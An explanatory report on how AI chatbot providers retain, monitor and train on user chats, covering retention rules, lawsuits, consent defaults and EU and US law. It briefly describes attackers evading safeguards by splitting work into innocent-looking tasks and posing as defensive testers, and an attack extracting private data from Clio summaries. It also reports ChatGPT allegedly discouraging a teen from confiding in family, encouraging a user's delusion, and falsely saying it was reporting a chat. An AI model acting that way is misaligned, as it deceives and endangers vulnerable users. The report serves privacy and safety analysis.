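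Stolen passwords and access keys are another reason to compare requests over time. A thief using a bank's account may send only requests that look harmless, and the provider can notice the theft only if it knows how the bank normally uses the service.

Providers don't always need the full text of chats to prevent misuse. Anthropic has described summarizing conversations and then searching an account's summaries for patterns that reveal misuse, such as a network of fake political commenters.

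An invented example shows how much a record helps a provider detect attackers. Suppose a weak warning sign appears in 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of attackers' requests, and that 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers. The provider flags an account once enough of its requests show the sign.

| Requests examined per account | Signs needed for a flag | Attackers flagged, out of 100 | Innocent accounts flagged |
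|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 7 | 88 | 4,100 |
| 300 | 17 | Nearly all | 140 |

Someone who sends ten requests a day takes 30 days to reach 300, while an attacker's software might send that many in minutes. The real gain would be smaller, because the calculation assumes requests are independent, and some honest people, such as security researchers, set off warnings all the time.

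A provider could do everything in this table with a running count for each account and no stored text. The best argument for keeping the text is that a count isn't enough to decide whether a flagged account belongs to a burglar or a researcher, or to find out who has already used a newly discovered trick.

### The 30-day rule for Anthropic's strongest models

Until June 2026, businesses could use Anthropic's generally available models under a zero data retention contract. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for both, even when customers used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that this requirement overrode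 existing zero-retention agreements. Customers could still use older models on the old terms.

Anthropic promised at launch not to train new Claude models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, according to the announcement quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Under the June wording of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, staff could open a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers did this with tools that prevented copying or downloading, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required keeping it.

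The version of the page from November or later is looser. Its exception to deletion covers data that automated systems have flagged, a lower bar than an investigation, and it no longer mentions tools that prevent copying. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, gives 30 days as a minimum. By November 9 the list had grown to six models, including versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

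None of this affected people with Free, Pro or Max accounts, because Anthropic already kept their chats "for safety purposes", according to the June page. The policy that businesses objected to in June was close to the one consumers already had.

### Customers who refused, and the design that followed

Banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models because of Anthropic's data retention requirement, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Many such firms must follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Letting another company hold their data can also require them to notify every customer and rewrite contracts. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5, according to a headline carried by TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. Constellation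 Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the episode a "big unforced error", since OpenAI and other rivals had stuck with zero retention.

On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement that it had developed with more than 100 customers, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. If they find something, they alert the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays for the storage.

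The system entered public beta on November 23 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). Each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Anthropic keeps no copy once the data has reached the customer's storage, and it does not use the data to train models or classifiers. The June promise ruled out only training new Claude models and uses unrelated to safety, so it still allowed training classifiers. Support for Microsoft's Foundry platform was still to come.

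The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else who uses these models. In September, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that it would still apply to subscribers outside the enterprise programme.

Before the launch, Popular AI (2026) rightly objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a compulsory copy to the customer's cloud does not eliminate it. The copy can still leak from there, and a court can still demand it. But a bank already guards records more sensitive than its prompts, and one fewer company now holds the prompts. This is a modest improvement for the bank's own customers, who never chose Claude.

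Anthropic's interim arrangement is harder to reconcile with its argument. While the new system was being prepared, Anthropic let eligible businesses use Fable 5 and its successors for internal applications with zero retention. Live classifiers still ran, but Anthropic stored no record of these customers' requests. It evidently judged that it could do without records from vetted companies for a few months. Any need for retention therefore depended on the customer as well as the model's capabilities.

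### What OpenAI and Google ask of business customers

OpenAI announced on August 19 that it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models, whereas Anthropic requires data logs (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI's method, Private Safety Processing, resembles Anthropic's later design. Automated systems look for patterns in content that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores encrypted with keys only the customer has. OpenAI receives the category and severity of a problem but none of the text, and can use this information to decide whether to act against the account.

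| Arrangement | Who holds the text | For how long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models, default | Anthropic or the cloud provider | At least 30 days | Automated systems; approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| The same, with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Rolling window of unstated length | Automated systems; customer's staff |
| OpenAI's API, default | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Automated systems; authorised staff |
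| OpenAI's API, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | No period stated | Automated systems; customer's staff |

The two companies differ less than headlines suggest. OpenAI requires prior approval for zero retention, and many API features, including stored files and agents, are not eligible. It can also withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models, with written notice. Under one form of withdrawal, it keeps encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. Under another, which it can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law.

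Google's documentation for the Gemini API listed a 55-day retention period for abuse monitoring in 2025, and may have changed since. Google also operates the new safeguards for customers who use Claude through its managed service, and all the data stays in Google's environment.

### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic's June page cites two cases from 2025. In one, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In the other, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 targets, splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling the model it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic took about ten days to work out the extent of that operation. A third case, from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, involved roughly 50 organisations. Pogorelec describes an AI agent that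 delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

These cases show that attackers spread their work over many requests, and the ten-day investigation would have been very difficult without stored conversations. They are weaker evidence that retained logs catch what live checks miss, because Anthropic has said little about what first alerted it. Anthropic also found the two 2025 cases under its ordinary retention rules, before it extended retention to zero-retention customers. Those two cases therefore can't show that attackers were hiding among these customers, although a thief with a bank's access key could do so.

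A lack of known attacks from zero-retention accounts is also poor reassurance, because if one went unnoticed, nobody would have the logs to prove it.

A provider could answer much of this question by replaying known attacks. It would run its live checks alone, then add 3, 30 and 90 days of chat history, and publish how many attacks each version caught and how many innocent accounts it flagged. No provider appears to have published such a test.

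Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose 30 days, beyond saying that detection takes "a meaningful period of time". The number may be a convention, since OpenAI was already keeping API logs for 30 days in 2023. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, so at least one large provider accepts a much shorter period for some consumer chats.

Keeping chats for three days would be enough to catch best-of-N jailbreaking, which an attacker can finish in an afternoon. It would be too short for an investigation like the ten-day one, unless the provider copied the relevant chats at the first alarm. A 90-day period would help with slow campaigns, but it would store three times as many chats for a thief to steal as a 30-day period. The extra benefit is limited to attacks that nobody notices in the first 30 days, because providers move flagged chats into storage with longer limits. Between one and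 four weeks seems defensible for text, with simple counts kept longer. The public evidence is too thin to choose more precisely.

Misuse detection doesn't justify storing ordinary chats for years. If 30 days is enough for the models that worry Anthropic most, detection can't explain keeping a training copy for five years or a ChatGPT history indefinitely. Deleting a chat also does little harm to detection, as long as the provider has a few weeks to finish its checks.

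### Chat logs as evidence for people a chatbot has harmed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide that April. They had searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT that filled more than 3,000 printed pages. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

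OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that the family had quoted the chats selectively. Both accounts rely on the full chat history. If ChatGPT had deleted chats after 30 days, the family would have found only those from mid-March onwards, and nobody could have compared them with those from December.

Some families find the chats only months after a death. Laura Reiley wrote in the New York Times in August 2025 that her family found her daughter's ChatGPT conversations about five months after her daughter died. Families in California generally have two years to sue over a wrongful death, so even Gemini's default of deleting chats after 18 months could erase them before the deadline. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but it can't expect one from a family that doesn't yet know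 the chats exist.

Seven more people or their families sued OpenAI in November 2025. One of them, Allan Brooks, had spent about three weeks that May believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He still had the full transcript and shared it. A former OpenAI researcher who read it found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks it was reporting their conversation to the company.

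One reply is that users and families could keep the copies instead of the provider. This worked for Brooks, who had recovered and knew what had happened to him. It is much less reliable for someone still in a crisis, or for a teenager who hides the chats from the people who would later need them. It also fails if the family can't open the account. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's long storage of the chats had not helped the family. According to the suit, the company had refused to give the estate the full chats, and much of what the estate knew came from videos the son had posted online.

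A family's own copy would also lack the provider's internal records. The ChatGPT exports that researchers have described did not include safety flags. To argue that a company knew someone was in danger, a family needs both those flags and the text they refer to. Anthropic keeps safety scores for years after it deletes the text, but a score would prove little without the message it refers to.

Automatic deletion would therefore be safer if users were warned, could easily save their chats first, and could name someone to open the account after their death. Even then it would destroy some evidence. User deletion can destroy evidence too. If Adam Raine had cleared his history in March, OpenAI might have erased its own copy by the time his parents looked at his phone. But a teenager who knew that a parent could always recover deleted chats might not write them, and might not ask anyone for help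 either.

### Safety features that draw on earlier chats

Earlier chats can also help a service respond before any harm occurs. A question that would otherwise seem harmless may mean something different if the person asking it wrote about suicide last week. ChatGPT may therefore use limited information from past conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even in a temporary chat. OpenAI says automated systems also monitor for serious misuse, and that it may refer the most severe risks, such as a threat to someone's life, to human reviewers.

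These features don't need a full archive. A short note that someone was recently in crisis, set to expire after a few weeks, could prompt a more careful answer without the service keeping a year of conversations. The note would still be among the most sensitive things a service could store about a person, and it could be wrong. A user who deletes the chat would reasonably expect the note to be deleted too, but that may be when keeping it a little longer is most useful.

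## Is a default setting consent, and what does the law require?

Leaving a setting alone does not count as consent under EU law, and it is poor evidence of what a user wants. But a company can often lawfully train on chats without consent. In the EU, it can argue that it has a legitimate interest in training and that the user's interests do not outweigh it. In most of the United States, it mainly has to avoid misleading people.

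### How much does a default decide?

In a well-known experiment on privacy defaults, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (*Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, 2002) asked 277 members of an online panel whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. Each person saw one of four versions of a tick box.

| Text beside the box | Box at the start | Agreed to contact |
|---|---|---|
| Notify me about more health surveys | Empty | 48.2% |
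| Notify me about more health surveys | Ticked | 73.8% |
| Do NOT notify me about more health surveys | Empty | 96.3% |
| Do NOT notify me about more health surveys | Ticked | 69.2% |

The usual opt-in, an empty "Notify me" box, got half as much agreement as the usual opt-out, an empty "Do NOT notify me" box. But the two differ in wording as well as in the default. In a second experiment, with 235 people, Johnson and colleagues used "yes" and "no" buttons to vary these separately. With the positive wording, 89.2% agreed when "yes" was already selected, 59.9% when "no" was, and 88.5% when neither was and people had to choose.

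These figures give a rough estimate of how many people accept whatever they find. Suppose a share *a* of people make a real choice, and a fraction *p* of those agree. Then

agreement with "no" selected = a × p

agreement with "yes" selected = a × p + (1 − a)

The difference between the two, 1 − a, is the share who leave the default alone, here about 29%. Of the 71% who chose, about 85% agreed, close to the result when neither option was preselected. So most of this panel wanted the surveys, and the "no" default concealed that. A "yes" default for training on chats could conceal objections in the same way.

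The same arithmetic shows why a low opt-out rate proves little. In Malki and colleagues' British survey, 7% of chatbot users had opted out of training. That would happen if everyone had considered the setting and 93% were content, or if only 10% had looked at it and 70% of those had refused. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* reports that 53% of respondents did not know, or were not sure, that companies train on their conversations, so many users can't have considered the setting. DuckDuckGo sells itself on privacy, so it has an interest in that result.

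Even people who confide in chatbots seldom opt out of training. Among those Kwesi and colleagues asked about the option, 14% had opted out for emotional conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) excluded users who had opted out from its sample of messages, so OpenAI could supply a much better figure. No provider seems to have published the share of users who opt out.

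Defaults do not always matter this much. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the button experiment with 1,920 Americans and found that the default had no overall effect, with 60.5% agreeing under opt-out and 61.1% under opt-in. Wording made a large difference, with 91.7% agreeing to the positive version and 28.9% to the negative one. In a further test, about receiving information on organ donation, the wording effect reversed, with 24.9% for the positive version and 64.6% for the negative one.

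The simplest explanation is that many people overlooked the word "not". Someone who misses it might click "yes" to get surveys, which counts as a refusal, or "no" to avoid leaflets about organ donation, which counts as agreement. If so, the replication measured confusion as much as preference. The organ donation test did show a default effect, with 50.2% agreeing under opt-out and 37.3% under opt-in, although the paper's abstract reports none.

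So a default may have little influence on people who see the question and have a reason to answer it. But for most chatbot users, the training switch is in a settings menu that they may never open.

The closest large-scale figure for AI training comes from websites. Site owners can publish a signal asking AI companies not to train on their pages, and some hosting platforms add it automatically. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. On platforms that had switched the signal on in advance, 60% to 95% of sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on themselves.

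Different platforms attract different customers, so the default may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains most of it. These defaults block AI training on the site's content, whereas chatbots usually allow training on users' chats by default. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent" because the platform's decision looks like the site owner's. A Czech shopkeeper has not decided to refuse AI training just because their platform does, just as a ChatGPT user who never opened the settings has not decided to agree to it.

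### The argument that silence is not consent

The objection to training by default can be set out in four steps:

1. A person consents by doing something that expresses agreement.
2. Doing nothing can express agreement only if the person knows that someone is asking and that silence will count as "yes".
3. Many chatbot users don't know that anyone is asking them about training.
4. So an untouched setting does not show that a user has consented.

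Accepting a provider's terms at sign-up is no evidence of what a user thinks about training, though the provider could argue that the user did act. The woman who wrote to Tom must have clicked a button to accept the terms, but she would have clicked the same button whatever they said about training.

Silence can sometimes express agreement. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving it to Tuesday and asks for objections, silence means yes. The philosopher A. John Simmons set out the conditions for this in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976). People must know that the situation calls for their consent, and they must have a reasonable time to object, with a clear end. Objecting must be easy and must not harm them too much.

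Providers reply that they told users and let them refuse. OpenAI, for example, describes training in its policy and help pages, and anyone can switch it off. This reply has some merit, because no company can make people read, and online services could hardly operate if contracts bound only those who had read them. But the provider decides how visible the question is, and when it wants people to notice a price rise or a new feature, it puts a message on the screen. A sentence in a policy and a switch in a menu make refusal easy for people who already know about training, but they don't meet Simmons's requirement that people know they are being asked.

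Most users might well agree to training on their chats if someone asked, since only 9% of Malki and colleagues' respondents were quite or very concerned about it. That would make the harm of not asking smaller, but silence still wouldn't be consent. A neighbour who would gladly lend you a ladder may still object if you take it from the garage without asking. The people who would have refused also bear the whole burden of not being asked, and they may be the ones with the most sensitive chats.

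### Anthropic's consent screen

Anthropic's 2025 change of terms is a good test of the argument that a default is consent because users were told about it, since the company put the question to them on screen. Under an older, undated version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic trained on a conversation only if its safety systems had flagged it, the user had reported it, or the user had explicitly opted in. The company reversed that default on August 28, 2025.

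Existing users saw a pop-up window with a large heading about updates to the consumer terms and policies and a big black "Accept" button, according to The Verge's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025). Below the button, a line in smaller print about allowing Anthropic to train on the user's chats and coding sessions appeared beside a switch already set to "On". The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) also describes a faint "Not now" button. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

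The Decoder reported that anyone who had not opted out by the original deadline of September 28 would be allowing the training. Under the milder rule in Anthropic's announcement, which now gives the later deadline of October 8, users had to make a selection after that date before they could continue using Claude. Ignoring the pop-up therefore did not enrol anyone, but pressing "Accept" without noticing the switch did.

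The screen meets Simmons's conditions better than a switch that users have to find for themselves. It reached every existing user, gave them about a month to decide (later extended), and let them refuse with one tap and no stated penalty. It does worst on awareness, because the heading was about new terms, one button accepted both the terms and the training, and a person in a hurry had good reason to think that "Accept" was the way back to their chat. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many people left the switch on, and the figure would mean little without a comparison group whose switch started at "Off".

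Anthropic also describes the choice in different ways. In its log of changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it may use chats "if you choose to allow us to". The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 allows training "unless you opt out", according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Only the second description is accurate for someone who never noticed the switch.

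When a user refuses, Anthropic still uses chats that the user reports or rates and conversations flagged for safety review. It uses the flagged conversations to detect harmful content, enforce its policies and do safety research.

### What the switch is called and what refusing costs

ChatGPT's switch is called "Improve the model for everyone". The label describes a benefit to other people but doesn't mention the user's chats, so turning it off sounds slightly selfish. If the same switch were labeled "Train on my chats", more people would probably turn it off. The wording in Anthropic's pop-up was plainer because it mentioned both the chats and the training.

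The setting's label has also changed. One Reddit user quoted by Ali and colleagues complained that it used to be called "chat history and model training" and that none of the guides reflected the change. The old name was clearer about training, but the old setting was worse because it tied chat history to training. Another user suspected that OpenAI had deliberately broken scrolling for people who opted out. Ali and colleagues report this only as a suspicion, but it shows how little some users trust the setting.

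Gemini still uses one setting, "Keep activity", both to save chats and to allow training on them, so someone who leaves it on may only want to find last week's chat. Google can't tell from the setting whether they also accept the training.

EU law treats a penalty for refusing as a reason to doubt consent. Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted in PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026), wrote that "consent is only valid where refusal carries no detriment." She was writing about identity checks, but the principle is general. Losing chat history is a detriment to someone who uses it every day, though a small one compared with losing the account.

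### What EU law requires on storage and deletion

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever it is based. The UK has kept very similar rules. Three of the GDPR's requirements directly affect how long providers keep chats.

Under the GDPR's storage limitation rule, a company may keep data that identify people only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. The GDPR gives no number of days, so the limit depends largely on the purpose. If the purpose is to let the woman reopen her letter, OpenAI can argue that it needs the letter until she deletes it. That argument does not cover a separate training copy, and the provider has to show how long it needs that copy for training. Removing the account name is not enough to avoid the rule, because the letter remains personal data if its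 contents could reasonably identify the family.

The French data protection authority enforced this rule against Discord, a messaging service, in 2022. It found that Discord had no written retention policy and still held about 2.5 million accounts of French users who had not logged on for more than three years. It fined the company €800,000 for this and other breaches, and Discord began deleting accounts that had been inactive for two years. An abandoned ChatGPT account that still holds old chats looks like a similar case.

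Article 25(2) of the GDPR requires a company to process, by default, only the personal data it needs for each purpose. This covers how much data it collects, how extensively it uses them, how long it stores them and who can access them.

No court or regulator seems to have decided whether chatbots in the EU must delete old chats by default. One reason to require it is that few people need a three-year-old chat about a spreadsheet, and Google's 18-month limit shows that a large service can work with an end date. However, people expect a history to last until they clear it, and a service that deleted chats without a clear warning could harm them. It is safer to conclude only that a provider with no time limit must be able to justify having none.

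Article 25(2) of the GDPR does less to stop providers from training on chats by default. It limits the data a company may use for each purpose, but a provider can declare training a separate purpose. Whether that purpose is lawful depends on the legal basis, which other GDPR provisions cover.

The right to erasure lets people demand deletion when a company no longer needs their data, when they withdraw consent, when they successfully object to the processing, or when the processing was unlawful. A company normally has a month to respond and can take up to two more for complex requests. It may refuse if, for example, it needs the data for a legal claim. Tom also has this right because the letter is about him, but he has no practical way to find the letter.

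### Why providers rely on "legitimate interests"

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. One is consent, which requires a clear affirmative act. Under the law's preamble, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity are not enough, and the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a pre-ticked cookie box in the 2019 *Planet49* case. If Anthropic relied on consent, a switch already set to "On" would very probably not be valid consent, as The Decoder argued.

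However, Anthropic also claims a "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI has a positive effect on society (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Legitimate interests are another of the six legal bases, and a company that relies on them must tell people and let them object, but doesn't have to ask first. If Anthropic relies on this basis, the pop-up is a notice with a way to refuse, even though its announcement calls it a choice to "allow" training.

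Providers have reason to prefer this basis, since far fewer people would probably opt in than now leave training switched on. People can also withdraw consent at any time, which is awkward once a model has trained on their chats. A better reason is that consent can't cover everyone in a chat. The woman can agree to training on her own words, but not on behalf of Tom or their mother.

A company that relies on legitimate interests must pass a three-part test. Its interest must be lawful and specific, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not override it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied this test to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024*, at the request of the Irish regulator.

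The Board accepted that building a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest. To decide whether the data is needed, it asks whether the developer could reach the same goal with less personal data, or none. This is a hard question for providers, none of which has shown how many chats it needs.

When weighing the company's interests against users', the Board asks what people can reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company and the nature of the service. Mentioning training in a privacy policy does not settle this by itself. The Board also lists measures that can tip the balance in the company's favour, such as removing identifiers, leaving a gap between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object, and offering an opt-out that requires no reason. The training switches in ChatGPT and Claude are opt-outs of this kind, but neither OpenAI nor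 Anthropic tells users how long it waits before adding a new chat to a dataset.

Under the opinion, a developer may call a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. If a developer trained on data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase the data or, in a serious case, the whole model.

The providers' position is weakest on health data. The GDPR forbids processing such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not on that list. Explicit consent is an exception, but the mother with Parkinson's disease has not given it. A provider can reply that it isn't looking for health data and tries to filter it out. The Board's opinion does not cover this problem.

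In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. It accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The ruling gives providers less support for training on chats, because people know that strangers can read a public post, but few would expect anyone else to use a letter they wrote with a chatbot.

### The Italian fine and the proposal to change the law

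Italy's data protection authority was the first to test the question. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data before identifying a proper legal basis. It also faulted OpenAI for not informing people adequately, not reporting the 2023 bug that exposed chat titles, and not checking users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine, which had been the best-known European penalty over a chatbot's training.

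In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. To clarify the legal basis, one new article would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, provided they limit the data they use and give people an unconditional right to object. Another change would make an exception for sensitive data, such as health details, that remain in a dataset or model despite serious efforts to keep them out.

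The first change would make little difference to chat users, because providers already rely on legitimate interests and offer an opt-out. The exception for sensitive data matters more, because it would remove the strongest legal argument against training on the letter to Tom. The European Parliament and the member states had not yet agreed on the package when the EU's data protection authorities commented in February 2026.

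### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company usually needs no legal basis to train on adults' chats. It does have to follow state laws and keep its own promises.

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to have a business delete personal information it collected from them. The business has 45 days to comply and can extend this once by another 45. It can refuse for several reasons, including security and legal duties, and the right does not cover properly de-identified data. Since 2025, under the law, personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it, though it is unclear what a company would have to do to delete it from there.

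California's right to deletion covers only information collected from the person who asks. The woman could have her letter deleted, but Tom could not, because he never typed anything. California also requires a business to disclose how long it keeps each category of data, or how it decides. The business may not keep data longer than is reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose, a limit similar to the EU's storage limitation.

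Elsewhere the main safeguard is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024 it warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow training on data they already held could break the law. Loizos (2025) recalled the warning in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, when Anthropic changed its terms. The FTC had applied the same idea in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which promised never to share customers' details, then changed its policy and rented them out.

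Anthropic's change would probably pass this test. The company announced the new terms, showed every user a pop-up and excluded old chats unless the user resumed them. The FTC's warning is about secrecy, so a company that openly asks a badly designed question faces much less legal risk from it than from the EU's rules on consent.

The FTC's 2023 case against Amazon comes closest to the subject of deleted chats. Amazon's Alexa assistant records what people say to it, and the company kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion. According to the complaint, which the Justice Department filed on the FTC's behalf, Amazon kept the written transcripts even after parents had asked it to delete the recordings, and kept some location data that users had asked it to delete. The complaint alleged that Amazon had a motive to keep children's recordings, because children speak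 differently from adults and the recordings helped train Alexa to understand them.

Amazon denied breaking the law but paid $25 million to settle. The order also barred it from using data covered by a deletion request to create or improve its products. "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law," Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote in a statement that two colleagues joined.

The claim about indefinite storage rested on a federal law that limits how long companies may keep data from children under 13. No such federal limit covers adults' chats. The claim about broken promises applies more widely because it rested on the general ban on deception. If a chatbot provider told adults that it had deleted their chats but kept training on them, the FTC could bring the same kind of case.

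The FTC can also go further than a fine. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo app, settled an FTC complaint that it had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. A provider that never promises deletion avoids this risk, which gives American companies a reason to promise less.

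## Which designs protect users and still let models improve?

A provider can protect users by keeping chats for less time, limiting who can read them, or learning from them without keeping the text.

### Four defaults compared

The table compares four defaults for someone who writes 40 chats a month and leaves the settings alone. It assumes the provider trains on ordinary chats but not on temporary ones, as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do by default, and deletes chats on time. Under "temporary unless saved", chats the user doesn't save disappear when closed, and the provider keeps a copy for up to 30 days. No large chatbot seems to make ordinary chats temporary or delete them after 30 days by default.

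| | Keep until deleted | Delete after 18 months | Delete after 30 days | Temporary unless saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to old chats | Best: everything stays | Good: covers most reuse | Poor: a chat can vanish while the user still needs it | Full for saved chats, none for the rest |
| Exposure to leaks | Highest: 2,400 chats after five years, and growing | High: about 720 chats | Low: about 40 chats | Fairly low: about 40 short-lived copies, plus saved chats |
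| Exposure to legal demands | Highest: a demand can reach the first chat | High: a demand can reach back 18 months | Low: about a month, unless a court or police request stops deletion | Low for unsaved chats, with the same exception |
| Training value | High: recent and old chats | High: old chats cover a long project | Fairly high: recent chats only | Low: only saved chats, a biased sample |
| Misuse detection | Good: more history than most checks need | Good, for the same reason | Good: matches Anthropic's 30-day rule | Good with a 30-day copy, weaker with 72 hours |
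| Who loses most | People who never tidy up, and others named in their chats | Families who discover the chats late | Users who return to old work | Users who can't foresee what they will need |

Misuse detection barely changes across the defaults in the table, and training value falls sharply only when chats are temporary. The choice among the other three defaults is therefore mostly a trade-off between the user's convenience and their exposure. Neither misuse detection nor training is much of a reason to store chats for years.

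A default of deleting chats after 30 days would erase the woman's letter to Tom, perhaps just before she had to write to him again. If chats were temporary unless saved, she could keep the letter with one click. But a teenager hiding a crisis probably wouldn't save the chats a parent might later need.

Saving chats also rebuilds the archive. If the woman kept one chat in ten, she would have 240 after five years, compared with 2,400 if the service kept everything. The letter would probably be among the 240, because people save what matters to them, which is often sensitive.

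Legal exposure may grow as police learn to search for users by their prompts. In a reverse warrant, investigators give the provider some text and ask who typed it. Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law centre, describes a reverse warrant served on OpenAI and contrasts it with an FBI warrant to xAI for the Grok prompts of a suspect already identified. If a provider keeps everything, a reverse warrant could reach anyone who ever typed something similar, including someone writing a novel. Deleting chats after 30 days would limit its reach to the past month.

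### Separate settings and donated chats

The simplest change is to give each purpose its own setting. Christakis argues that users should be able to turn training off and still keep their full history on all their devices, and that their choice about training should not affect the retention period. Google's "Keep activity" does not meet the first requirement, and Anthropic's five-year period for training copies does not meet the second. Christakis would also split "model improvement" into training, product analysis and safety, so that people know what they are refusing.

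OpenAI already lets people opt out of training and still keep their chat history, so this design works at scale. However, it doesn't reduce the amount of stored chat data, and extra settings help only people who find them. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which users struggled to find the right settings page.

A provider could instead leave training off and ask people to donate chats in return for money or free access, as WildChat did. Donating a chat is much better evidence of consent than leaving a default setting unchanged, but the chats would be a biased sample, and the woman still couldn't consent for Tom. Nobody can recall a public dataset once others have downloaded it, so a provider would do better to keep donated chats private and only for a limited time.

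### Keeping summaries instead of chats

Developers also want to know what people use a chatbot for and where it fails. Anthropic's Clio answers such questions without staff reading individual chats. It works in five steps:

1. A model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. A program groups descriptions with similar meanings.
3. It discards groups that come from too few chats or accounts.
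4. A second model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group and writes a title and summary.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that contain private information.

The letter to Tom might end up in a group about arranging care for ageing parents, with no trace of Tom.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested Clio, which groups chats by topic, on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. It recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 Claude conversations, none of the final groups contained private data. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic also used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which no single conversation would have revealed.

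Those tests did not include an attacker trying to extract a person's secrets. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested such an attack in *CLIOPATRA*, running their own copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. The attacker already knew a few facts about a person and could add chats to the data. In the setup most favourable to the attacker, the summaries revealed the person's illness in well over half of cases, and automated privacy checks missed major leaks. The attack worked less often when Clio analysed more chats.

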